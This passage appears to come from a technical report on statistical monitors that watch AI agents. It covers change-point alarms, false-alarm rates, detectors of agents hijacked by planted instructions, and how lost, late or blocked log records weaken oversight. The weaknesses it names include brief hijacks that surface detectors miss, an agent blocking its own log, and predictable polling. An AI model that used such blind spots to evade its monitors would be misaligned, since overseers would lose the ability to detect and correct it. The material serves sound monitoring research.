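| 10,000 hours | 1.9 h | 46% | 7.7 h | 5% |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about half an hour to the delay with timing information and almost two hours without it. The added delay is a modest drawback if the agent stays off task until someone intervenes, but a serious one if most off-task spells are short.

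The first-order formula leaves out constants that matter less as false alarms become rarer. For this example, a closer calculation gives a threshold of 8.4 and a delay of about 1.6 hours with timing, and a threshold of 6.6 and a delay of about 5.6 hours without it. Gary Lorden proved in 1971, assuming independent observations, that no method can have a smaller worst-case delay than CUSUM to first order when false alarms are very rare. *Asymptotic operating characteristics of an optimal change point detection* cites a 2003 proof by Fuh that extends the result to hidden Markov models, where the observations come from one model before the change and another after it.

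The guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only if the model of on-task behaviour is right. Silence adds evidence at 8 nats per hour, so 63 minutes of silence alone is enough to trigger an alarm. If one on-task action in a hundred were followed by a two-hour wait for someone's approval, the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every hundred actions, or roughly once a working day instead of once in 1,000 hours. Switching off the silence term during such waits would prevent these false alarms.

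The rate is also per agent. A company that runs 10,000 agents around the clock, each with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, would get 240 false alarms a day.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

The 5% error rate of a conventional statistical test applies to a single check of the data. A monitor checks the data after every action, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

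An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of evidence that the agent is off task, and it is never negative. If the agent is on task, the measure's expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor decides to stop. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games is unlikely ever to hold 100 dollars. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α while the agent is on task is at most α, however often anyone checks it. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole session.

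The likelihood ratio between "off task from the start" and "on task from the start" is an e-process. In the two-state example, it would reach 100 after about an hour, on average, if the agent was off task from the start. But the ratio can fall arbitrarily close to zero while the agent is on task, so it reacts very slowly if the agent goes off task after hours of good work.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a remedy called an e-detector, which places a new one-dollar bet at every observation. Adding up all the bets gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and taking the largest gives CUSUM. If the likelihood ratio for the newest observation is r, the sum M has a simple update:

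new M = (1 + old M) × r.

An alarm threshold of 12,000 guarantees an average of at least 12,000 on-task observations before a false alarm, which is 1,000 hours at 12 actions per hour. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's because it bounds only the average time before a false alarm. Even with a mean of 1,000 hours, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 hours is roughly 10%. Each observation can include the length of the gap before the action, so the sum can use timing too.

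Both guarantees require a known distribution for on-task behaviour. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a calibration set of normal examples and let the monitor update its estimate of what has shifted as data arrive. Their proof that the method controls false alarms holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments. On three real data streams, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones. Their theory assumes independent observations, but consecutive entries in an action log usually depend on each other.

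### Sample time against wall-clock time

The CUSUM in the two-state example uses both clocks. It adds evidence for every hour of silence, and at each action it adds or removes evidence depending on the mark. Many agent monitors use only one clock. For example, the monitor in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) counts steps, and the paper acknowledges that limits in physical time would need timestamps instead.

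Modgil's June 2026 replays of 20 coding runs show how a monitor can fail when its designer tunes it in units of seconds. In an earlier paper, Modgil had reported that an alarm on a slowly decaying score went off almost constantly. An audit found that the replay software had always given the score an elapsed time of zero, so the score had never decayed. Modgil then replayed the runs with the same score and nine different intervals between actions, from zero to ten minutes.

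The score is the "frustration" level in a model of 18 emotions, which responds to an agent's actions by eight fixed rules. The score decays towards 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever it is at least 0.7. The runs came from one public submission to SWE-bench Verified and had 25 to 59 actions each. Modgil also tested a second trigger that fires only when the score rises past 0.7 and cannot fire again until the score falls below 0.5.

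| Interval between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Runs in near-constant alarm afterwards | Median alarms per run, level | Median alarms per run, upward crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 s | 20 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 s | 19 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 s | 14 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 s | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 s or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler score, which adds 0.15 for each error and has the same half-life, showed the same pattern. Most of the pattern follows from how much the score decays between actions. With a minute between actions, the score keeps only 76% of its value from one action to the next, so even an unbroken series of errors can't raise it above 0.62. With a second between actions, it keeps 99.5%, so errors on a tenth of the actions eventually push it to its maximum.

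The sample-time counter in the same study was a CUSUM that adds 1 for each error, subtracts 0.1 for every action and alarms at 1. Its alarms were identical at every interval, but they had to be, because the formula doesn't contain time. The match therefore doesn't show that the alarms were right. Errors made up between 9% and 64% of the actions in these runs. When the share is above 10%, the sum tends to rise until it triggers an alarm, whether or not anything unusual is happening.

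Triggering on upward crossings replaces a constant alarm with one or two alerts, but it still gives no alert when intervals are long, for the same reason as the original alarm. Modgil's conclusion that it works at every pace is therefore too strong.

Real gaps are uneven, so Modgil also replayed the runs with sequences of gaps recorded from a live agent. In 19 of the 20 runs the score crossed the threshold once and stayed above it. When Modgil stretched the same gaps into the sensitive range between 1 and 30 seconds, the score crossed the threshold more than once in nine runs.

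The study has a single author, a small sample from one source and no reliable record of when an alarm would have been appropriate. Only one run had human labels, and in Modgil's earlier study three annotators had agreed on when to intervene barely more often than chance. A second version of the paper corrects three errors:

- The timings came from a scripted loop with a small model, and not from the logging hook of Claude Code as the first version stated.
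- A correlation of 0.53 between the two scores' critical intervals reflected only that both depend on the error rate.
- The abstract had claimed that real coding agents in general work fast enough to cause a constant alarm. According to the correction, a companion paper found that a production system with larger models acts more slowly, and that its shorter sessions gave the score too little evidence to reach its maximum.

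These weaknesses matter less for the main result, since it follows from the half-life, the step size and the threshold.

A likelihood-based CUSUM derives its steps from the action rates, so a change of pace counts as evidence instead of changing the sensitivity unnoticed. It still needs the right rates. If a slower language model made the on-task agent in the example act 1.2 times an hour instead of 12, W would rise by 6.5 nats per hour, causing a false alarm after about 1.3 hours. The designer can re-estimate the rates whenever the deployment changes, or use only the marks and accept a detection delay of 5.6 hours instead of 1.6.

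### What monitors achieve on agent traces

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold on future safety instead of the present state. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, over visible conditions such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. At each step, the monitor computes the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below the threshold.

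They tested it on a simulated self-driving system with no language model, in seven scenarios that end in a traffic violation or a collision. They measured false positives on separate runs that stayed safe.

| Alarm if the probability of staying safe is below | Warning before the violation | False positives on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
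| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The monitor gave its longest warnings at a threshold where it also flagged every safe run, so those warnings don't show whether it can predict violations. At the 30% threshold, it raised no false alarms and warned before all seven violations, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

The second test used a household agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. Without a monitor, 41% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted safety fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10% of its tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold gave 14% unsafe runs and 48% completed tasks. The response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as the threshold. An operator can tolerate many more false alarms if each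 one only adds a warning to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that a formal guarantee on the predicted probabilities would require at least 185 runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household tests, and sometimes far more. The guarantee would also assume that the visible conditions have the Markov property.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of e-processes to agents more directly. Another model, called a verifier, scores the agent's work after every step. E-valuator uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. This ratio would be an exact e-process if the two distributions were known. Because it is only an estimate, E-valuator replaces Ville's threshold of 1/α with one based on the highest ratio reached in each successful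 calibration run. The new threshold is set high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a share α of successful runs will ever cross it.

The method requires no assumption about how the scores depend on each other, but new runs must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. For 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer, it never raises an alarm.

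Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%. It flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly flagged 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, with an allowed rate of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. These error rates may be acceptable for saving computation, where a false alarm wastes one answer, but they are much too high for a monitor that calls a person.

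Both monitors process one step at a time and ignore how long each step took. The driving system runs at a fixed ten cycles per second, so its step count also measures elapsed time.

Direct evidence on detection delay is scarce. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares an agent's recent mix of actions with its mix at approval. It reports detecting drift 9 to 258 steps after it began, while a rule checker never raised an alarm. The tests used simulations and scripted pipelines in which no language model chose the tools. In the worked example, the simulated agent couldn't take any of the forbidden actions, so the rule checker had no violations to detect.

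*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a better benchmark for measuring delay. It contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five areas, including email and banking. Labels on all 71,024 steps show where a planted instruction enters and which later actions serve the attacker. The runs include 5,536 successful attacks, 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted, and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless runs with content that resembles an attack.

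A simple classifier based on surface features found 88% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end of the run, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent took one or two harmful actions and then went back to the user's task. This fits the theory of detection delay, since one or two actions leave little evidence. The runs average fewer than six steps, so even a good sequential monitor would have to act on very few observations. The steps also have no timestamps, so a monitor can't use timing on this benchmark, and researchers can measure delay only in steps.

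### When attacks are rare

Suppose one session in a thousand is hijacked, and a monitor detects 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are hijacked and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary sessions, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are true. To make half of the alarms true at the same detection rate, the designer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.09%.

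Published tests rarely show this effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations. Where the test data included both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then ran several detectors on AgentDrift and calculated what share of alarms would be true if 2% of sessions were hijacked. One detector, AlignmentCheck, is a published prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set.

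| Detector | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged | True alarms at 2% hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| GRU on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| Classifier on the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |

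The full-text classifier's apparent success came mostly from learning how the synthetic data were written. For example, the word "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training runs and in under 5% of attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the classifier to recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark of planted instructions, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. All the other detectors trained on AgentDrift did equally badly there.

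AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either benchmark, scored about 0.93 on AgentDojo with both language models. The Claude version flagged 3.8% of ordinary sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about a third of its alarms would be true (uncertainty range 20% to 59%), while nine in ten of the Llama version's alarms would be false. AlignmentCheck's developers had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so these results may be too favourable.

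The kind of ordinary work being monitored also affects how many alarms are true. For the logistic regression, 12% of alarms would be true at a 2% attack rate if all other sessions were routine, but only 4% if they were all hard negatives. Unfamiliar tools can also cause false alarms. When the researchers hid all tool names, the GRU's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74% at the same threshold. A threshold chosen on a benchmark therefore needs checking on the operator's own logs.

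All of these detectors score a session once, after it has ended. A live monitor that checks after every step has more chances to raise a false alarm, so its threshold would have to be stricter to keep the same false-positive rate per session.

A calibrated belief accounts for the rarity of hijacks only if the prior is right. In the worked example, an alarm from the monitor multiplies the odds of a hijack by 90. A filter that starts from AgentDrift's share of successful attacks, 44%, would report a 98.6% probability of a hijack after the alarm, when the correct figure is 8%. A designer who knows the real attack rate can correct this by dividing the odds by about 790. But the rate is usually unknown, and a designer who has seen only a short period without confirmed attacks can't tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

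Adding a second check helps more than slightly improving the first. If an independent check of the same quality examines every alarm, 89% of the alarms that pass both checks are true, and the two together still catch 81% of hijacks. An independent check is hard to find, though, because two language models that read the same log may well be misled by the same unusual but harmless session, in which case the second adds little.

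## Missing observations

The filters and alarms described so far assume that every action leaves a record and that every record reaches the monitor. In practice, records are lost when a connection drops, a disk fills up or someone misconfigures the logger. The damage to the inference depends partly on how many records are lost, but more on whether the loss is related to the agent's state.

### Three kinds of loss

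When a monitor polls an agent every five minutes, some replies may never arrive. Statisticians classify such losses with a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Missing Data in Discrete Time State-Space Modeling of Ecological Momentary Assessment Data* (Slipetz, Falk and Henry, 2023) explains the scheme using repeated surveys of psychiatric patients, but the scheme applies equally well to an agent.

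- Replies can get lost at random, for instance on an unreliable network. The chance of losing one is then the same whatever the agent is doing. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".
- The loss can depend on what the monitor has observed. For example, replies may often time out after the agent reports that it has started a large build, and that report is already in the log. The usual name is "missing at random", which is confusing because the losses follow a pattern.
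- The loss can depend on something the monitor hasn't observed. An off-task agent might run heavy jobs that make the polls time out, without any record of those jobs. This is "missing not at random".

In the first two cases the loss is usually ignorable, and the filter only has to predict across a longer gap. In the third case, a missing reply is evidence about whether the agent is on task. If 10% of replies get lost when the agent is on task and 40% when it is off task, each missing reply multiplies the odds of "off task" by four. After one missing reply, a 20% probability of "off task" should rise to 50%, but a filter that treats the loss as random leaves it at 20%.

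Slipetz and colleagues add two kinds of loss that occur only in time series. In one, loss depends on the clock, as when a log server goes down for maintenance every night. In the other, it depends on earlier values of the same variable. The researchers simulated these two and the three standard kinds (missing completely at random, missing at random and missing not at random), then fitted a state-space model, in which noisy measurements depend on a hidden state. Estimates had less bias and varied less when data were missing completely at random, at random or by the clock than when they were missing not at random or because of earlier values. The researchers class dependence on earlier values as a form of "missing not at random". Under the usual definition, though, this dependence causes trouble only when some of those earlier values are missing too.

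### Lost events leave no blank

A monitor that polls the agent can detect a missing reply because each poll should produce one. If the agent instead reports only when it acts, a lost record leaves no blank entry in the log, and the monitor can't distinguish it from an action that never happened.

Mei, Qin and Eisner (2019), in *Imputing Missing Events in Continuous-Time Event Streams*, point out a surprising consequence. Even if a logger drops each record by the flip of a coin, the events are missing not at random. If each event gets lost with probability ρ, the probability of a particular pattern of losses is

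(1 − ρ)^(number recorded) × ρ^(number lost).

This depends on the number of lost events, which nobody has observed, so the calculation has to include it.

Leaving out the factor for lost records can cause a large error. Suppose an agent in the two-state example is on task for an hour and the logger loses 10% of its records. The monitor should expect 1.2 lost actions in that hour. Without the factor, it would expect 12, a full hour's worth of actions on top of those in the log, because the calculation would treat a lost action as no less likely than a recorded one.

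### What random loss costs

Deleting each event independently with a fixed probability is called thinning. A thinned Poisson process is still a Poisson process, with a proportionally lower rate. If the logger in the two-state example loses half of the records at random, the monitor receives 6 records per hour from an on-task agent and 2 per hour from an off-task one. Within each state, the share of flagged records does not change.

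If the loss rate is known, the monitor can use these lower rates in the same filter. Silence then adds 4 nats of evidence per hour instead of 8, and flagged and unflagged records each arrive half as often, so the total evidence rate falls from 4.8 to 2.4 nats per hour. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the first-order detection delay doubles from 1.4 to 2.9 hours, and the share of off-task spells that last longer than the delay falls from 56% to 32%. If the monitor receives a random tenth of the records, the delay is 14 hours, and about one spell in 300 lasts longer than that.

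If a monitor isn't adjusted for the loss and still uses rates of 12 and 4 actions per hour when it receives only half the records, the CUSUM statistic rises by an average of 0.5 nats per hour while the agent is on task, instead of falling by 7.0. With the same threshold, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every six hours instead of every 1,000. A monitor that uses only the marks avoids this problem, because random loss doesn't change the share of flags. But it is slow even with a complete log, and losing half the records increases its delay from 5.8 to almost 12 hours.

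The incomplete log alone isn't always enough to estimate the loss rate. An agent that acts 12 times an hour and loses half its records produces the same log as one that acts 6 times an hour and loses none. Mei and colleagues discuss estimating the rate when some complete data are also available. For an agent, the designer could compare the log with full recordings of a few test sessions.

### A hook that records only successes

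Many loggers are hooks, small programs that the agent's software runs at certain events. Claude Code has one event for a tool call that succeeds (PostToolUse) and another for a call that fails (PostToolUseFailure). In an appendix to the June 2026 paper on replayed coding runs, Modgil reports that a logger registered only for the first event never records a failed command. Registering the logger for both events fixes this. The hook that Modgil released with the paper had this fault at first, but the paper's timings weren't affected because they didn't come from the hook.

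This loss depends on what the monitor hasn't observed, since the missing records are exactly those with bad results. A monitor that estimates reliability from such a log would find that every command succeeds. Modgil's simple error score would stay at zero. An agent that spends an hour honestly trying to fix a failing test might leave no records, and the two-state filter would then give a 94% probability that the agent was off task.

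The loss does little harm if the designer's rates account for it. Suppose that 10% of on-task actions and half of off-task actions fail, whether or not they are flagged. The faulty hook then records 10.8 actions per hour on task and 2 off task. The monitor gains 6.0 nats of evidence per hour, compared with 6.8 from a complete log that also marks the failures. It keeps most of the evidence from the failures because their absence lengthens the gaps between recorded actions more when the agent is off task.

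The designer can estimate these rates from labelled runs recorded through the same hook, even without knowing about the fault. The rates will be wrong if they come from a complete log, or if someone repairs the hook without re-estimating them. Logging each call before the tool runs exposes the fault, because every failed command then appears as a call that never returned.

### The logger as a hidden state

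Loggers also stop altogether. Suppose the monitor starts with a 2% belief that the agent is off task and then receives nothing for an hour. If the logger can't fail and the agent doesn't switch states during the hour, the belief rises to 98%. A 1% chance that the logger was down for the whole hour weakens the evidence from this silence as much as the rare approval waits did in the earlier example, so the belief rises only to about 5%.

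| Chance that the logger was down | Belief in "off task" after the silence | Belief that the logger was down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 96% |

Even a very reliable logger fails more often than an on-task agent goes an hour without acting, so a monitor that doesn't account for logger failures will attribute most outages to the agent's behavior.

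The usual filter can track both the agent and the logger if each hidden state is a pair, such as "on task, logger down", which gives four states. The generator contains the agent's switching rates and the logger's failure and repair rates. While the logger is down, the record rate is zero whichever state the agent is in, so silence during that time gives no evidence about the agent. Any record that arrives straight from the logger proves that the logger is up.

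Tracking the logger over time also corrects a weakness of the single 1% figure. A record that has just arrived shows that the logger was working a moment ago, so an outage can explain the silence that follows only if it began before the agent's next action. Suppose the logger breaks down once in 100 hours on average and stays down for the rest of the hour. An hour of silence right after a record then raises a 2% belief to about 33%, rather than 5%.

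This model treats the logger and the agent as independent, which they may not be. An off-task agent could accidentally stop its own log by filling the disk with output. If the logger is down for the hour with probability 1% when the agent is on task and 5% when it is off task, the silence raises the probability that the agent is off task from 2% to 12%. An agent or an outsider might also block the log on purpose, and past failure rates can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

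### Unstable states and critical arrival rates

Control engineers have studied lost readings most thoroughly for the Kalman filter. Suppose the hidden state is a number that grows by a factor a at each step, plus some noise, and each reading of it arrives with probability p. The number might be the gap between an agent's notes on a project and the project's real condition, if every mistake leads to further ones. The filter predicts the number at every step and corrects its prediction only when a reading arrives. As Mo and Sinopoli (2010) recount in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, this remains the optimal filter, but its average squared error stays bounded only if p is above a critical value.

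For a single number, the critical value follows from a short calculation. Each lost reading multiplies the error variance by about a², and the chance of j losses in a row since the last reading is p(1 − p)^j. The average variance is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of

[(1 − p) a²]^j over all j,

which is finite only if (1 − p)a² is less than 1, so p has to exceed 1 − 1/a². With a growth factor of 1.2, more than 31% of the readings must arrive.

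*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) makes this argument exact by comparing the true filter with two simpler ones, in which every reading resets the variance to a fixed value. One resets it to the lowest variance the true filter could have after a reading and the other to the highest, so the true variance always lies between theirs. Both simpler filters have the same critical rate, so the true filter must have it too.

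But the threshold depends on which average the engineer chooses. Each lost reading multiplies the typical size of the error by a, not a², so Censi finds that the mean absolute error is bounded whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/a. For a growth factor of 1.2, this threshold is 17%. At an arrival rate of 25%, the same filter therefore has a finite mean absolute error and an infinite mean squared error. Censi also considers other ways to average the filter's uncertainty, some of which have no critical rate.

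The filter doesn't suddenly break down when the arrival rate falls below the critical 31%. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, prove that the distribution of the error variance converges at any arrival rate above zero, under standard conditions on the system. Below the critical rate, this distribution has an infinite mean because long runs of losses produce rare but enormous errors. Thirteen losses in a row are enough for growth alone to multiply the error by more than ten. At an arrival rate of 25%, the last 13 observations have all been lost about 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% at an arrival rate of 35%. These percentages are more useful to an operator than knowing whether the mean is finite.

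Most hidden states of an agent are bounded and have no critical rate. The formula 1 − 1/a² is negative when a is below 1, because old errors shrink at each step. For example, the graded score in the Kalman example returns to its typical level and has a stationary variance of 1. Just before a reading, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.42 with readings every 5 minutes, 0.51 with one every 10 minutes and 0.80 with one every 50 minutes. Without readings, it would be 1. In the two-state example, the belief returns to 20% without readings. The monitor loses its information about the present state, but its error can't grow beyond that of an estimate based only on the long-run averages.

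### When regular sampling makes losses worse

Some systems tolerate far fewer lost readings than the formula suggests. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2013) gives an example with two hidden numbers. The first doubles at each step, the second doubles and changes sign, and a single sensor measures their sum. Readings at even steps give a different combination of the two numbers than readings at odd steps. The filter needs both combinations, so it can't determine the two numbers from even-step readings alone, however many it receives.

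With a growth factor of 2, at least about 94% of readings must arrive to keep the average error variance bounded, rather than the 75% given by the usual condition. Suppose that all the odd readings go missing for 2n steps. That takes only n losses, so its probability is the loss rate to the power n. Over those steps, the error variance in the missing combination grows by a factor of 4 per step, or 16^n in total. The average therefore stays bounded only if the loss rate is below 1/16.

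The problem comes from sampling in step with the system's own rhythm, and Park and Sahai prove that small random shifts in the sampling times remove it. If the sensor shifts each reading by an independent random amount known to the filter, the tolerable loss rate almost surely returns to one quarter. The shifts can be arbitrarily small because the theorem concerns only whether the average error is bounded, but very small shifts could still leave that error large. A fixed but irregular pattern, such as the fractional parts of multiples of √2, also works.

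The theorem covers linear systems with an unstable state, so applying it to an AI agent is an extrapolation. But the advice is easy to follow, and regular polling can mislead a monitor even if the hidden state is bounded. If an agent alternates between reading email and editing files every ten minutes, polling every twenty minutes will always show the same activity. Adding a random delay of up to ten minutes to each poll would reveal both.

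### Reconstructing lost events

An investigator may want to know which actions are missing, as well as how the losses affect the belief. Filling in missing data with plausible values is called imputation, and Mei and colleagues developed a way to do it for event streams. In their taxi example, if a log contains only drop-offs, two drop-offs far apart imply that the taxi picked someone up in between.

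One method starts with a neural Hawkes process trained on complete sequences. A particle filter could then simulate the lost events in time order and, at each recorded event, reduce the weight of every simulation in which that event was unlikely. This would waste most of the computation, because a simulation that omits a pick-up, for example, gets a low weight only at the next recorded drop-off.

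Particle smoothing avoids much of the waste by taking later records into account from the start. A second network reads the recorded events in reverse order. Its output changes the rates at which the method proposes lost events, so the method is more likely to propose a pick-up before a recorded drop-off. The method then reweights each simulation to correct for the difference between the proposals and the true model.

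Mei and colleagues tested this on ten artificial datasets and on real records of lifts and New York taxis. When they deleted half the events at random, the smoother's proposals gave the true missing events a higher probability than the filter's did in nearly every test sequence. The smoother also did better than the filter at loss rates from 10% to 90%. With 50 simulations, it took 300 to 400 milliseconds per event, which is fast enough for most agent logs but not for bursts of parallel calls.

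This imputation method requires complete sequences for training and a known pattern of loss. It is least helpful at the end of the log, because no later records exist yet, and live monitoring depends most on that part. The two-state example doesn't require imputation, because the thinned rates already account for every possible set of lost actions. Imputation becomes useful when lost actions influence later ones, for instance when a failed test that is missing from the log causes the next ten edits.

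A monitor should never treat imputed events as observations. They come from the model's assumptions and the recorded events, so counting them as new data would make the belief too confident. It is safer to compute the belief for each of the 50 reconstructions and take the weighted average. Simpler imputation can do worse than no imputation. In simulations by Slipetz and colleagues, a Kalman filter that handled the missing values itself did very well, while a popular imputation package recovered the model's parameters poorly, both with its default settings and when it used the previous time point.

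### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and a second log

Making losses visible is usually easier than reconstructing what went missing. The simplest way is to number the actions. If record 41 is followed by record 45, three records are missing. The number of lost events is then known, so the troublesome factor ρ^(number lost) is the same for every possible reconstruction and cancels. Random loss becomes ignorable again, as it is for a monitor that polls. Kar and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for the Kalman filter, that it can always detect whether a reading arrived.

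Sequence numbers also recover most of the timing evidence, because the monitor can still count the agent's actions. The table shows the effect in the two-state example, at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

| Log | Evidence per hour | First-order delay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.8 nats | 1.4 h |
| Half the records lost at random | 2.4 nats | 2.9 h |
| Same loss, with sequence numbers | 4.2 nats | 1.6 h |
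| Two independent logs, each losing half | 3.6 nats | 1.9 h |

The agent's software has to assign the sequence number when the agent makes the call. If the faulty hook numbered its own records, it would number only the successes, and the sequence would have no gaps.

A sequence number can't reveal a loss until another record arrives, so it doesn't help during an outage. The logger can also send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that confirms it is running. If all 60 heartbeats arrive during an hour without actions, the logger was running, and the belief in the example rises to 98% as before. If none arrives and outages are unrelated to the agent's state, the absence of logged actions is not evidence about that state, and the belief stays at 2% apart from the usual drift towards the base rate.

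Heartbeats can get lost too. If 5% of them go missing independently, one missing heartbeat is weak evidence of a failure, while the chance of losing three given heartbeats in a row is 1 in 8,000. With a heartbeat every minute, three in a row would still go missing by chance about every six days. Instead of applying a fixed rule, the monitor can treat heartbeats as another kind of record in the four-state filter, with a rate that depends only on the logger.

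A heartbeat confirms that the logger is running, but not that it records everything. The faulty hook could have sent every heartbeat while recording none of the failures. The operator can test for this by running a command that is certain to fail and checking whether it appears in the log.

A second log from another source, such as the model provider's record of requests, protects against random loss and outages. Park and Sahai extend their result to several independent channels. For a number that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, a single log that delivers 25% of the readings is below the 31% threshold. Two such logs together deliver 44% of the readings if they fail independently, which is enough. Logs that share a network connection or a disk will give less protection.

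## Delayed and out-of-order observations

A record that seems missing may only be late. Even with a complete log, a monitor can misjudge an agent if entries arrive hours after the actions or in the wrong order.

### Four times for one action

Suppose an agent starts uploading a file at 14:00. The logging hook writes the record at 14:02, when the upload finishes. The record reaches the monitor with the next batch at 14:30, and a person reviews the resulting alert at 17:00. A filter needs the time of the action, 14:00, because the record is evidence about the agent's state at that moment. An operator who relies on the reviewer can't respond before 17:00.

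If every record arrives d hours late, the monitor's newest evidence is about the agent's state d hours ago. The monitor uses the prediction step to turn its belief about that earlier state into a belief about the current one. In the two-state example, this step multiplies the belief's distance from the 20% base rate by e^(−0.5d).

| Delay | Share of the distance kept | A 90% belief becomes | Certainty becomes |
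|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 75% | 82% |
| 2 hours | 37% | 46% | 49% |
| 8 hours | 2% | 21% | 21% |

The last column shows the limit on what the monitor can conclude about the present. If records come half an hour late, an alarm that requires 90% confidence that the agent is off task now will never go off, whatever the log contains. The designer can instead base the alarm on the belief about the past, since an agent that was almost certainly off task two hours ago is worth checking even if it has probably returned. But a two-hour delay in the records still delays detection by two hours, and with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, this raises the share of off-task spells that end before the alarm from 44% to 75%.

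### Putting a late record in its place

Delays that vary from record to record can also make records arrive out of order. Suppose that after a person checks the agent at 12:00, the probability that it is off task is 2%. The agent takes a flagged action at 13:00, but the record of it is delayed. The record of an unflagged action at 14:00 arrives immediately, and the 13:00 record arrives a moment later. A filter that uses only the marks could handle the late record in three ways.

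| Treatment of the late flag | Belief at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 11% |
| Count it as an action at 13:00 | 34% |
| Count it as a new action at 14:00 | 56% |

The middle row is correct, and replay is the simplest way to compute it. The monitor goes back to the last belief it stored before 13:00, inserts the record and reruns the forward recursion up to the present. This gives exactly the same result as if the record had arrived on time.

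Replay requires storing old records and beliefs, and its computing time is proportional to the number of records since the late one. A two-state belief is a single number, so storing it after each of the 430,000 tool calls in the TraceLab data would take a few megabytes. A particle filter with 1,000 particles would need a thousand times as much memory. It could use less by storing its particles only after every hundredth record, but replays would then take longer.

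In fixed-lag smoothing, the monitor keeps only the records and beliefs from the last L minutes. When a late record falls within that window, the monitor inserts it and revises its beliefs about every moment in the window. Once a moment leaves the window, the belief about it is final. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes, a 30-minute window catches 95% of records and a 46-minute window catches 99%. A longer window doesn't have to delay alarms, because the monitor can act on its provisional belief about the present. Records that arrive too late for the window count as lost, and if off-task agents' records tend to arrive later, that loss isn't random.

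Replay often takes too much computation for radar systems, because a central computer that combines data from several radars has to follow many targets at once. Radar engineers therefore developed out-of-sequence updates, which apply a late measurement directly to the current estimate. In the example, the monitor works out how likely the agent was to be off task at 13:00, given its state at 14:00. That probability is 47% if the agent is off task at 14:00 and 3% if it is on task. The probability of a flag at 13:00 is then 10.4% if the agent is off task at 14:00 and 2.6% if it is on task. The flag therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is off task at 14:00 by 4.0 rather than 10, which gives the same 34% as replay.

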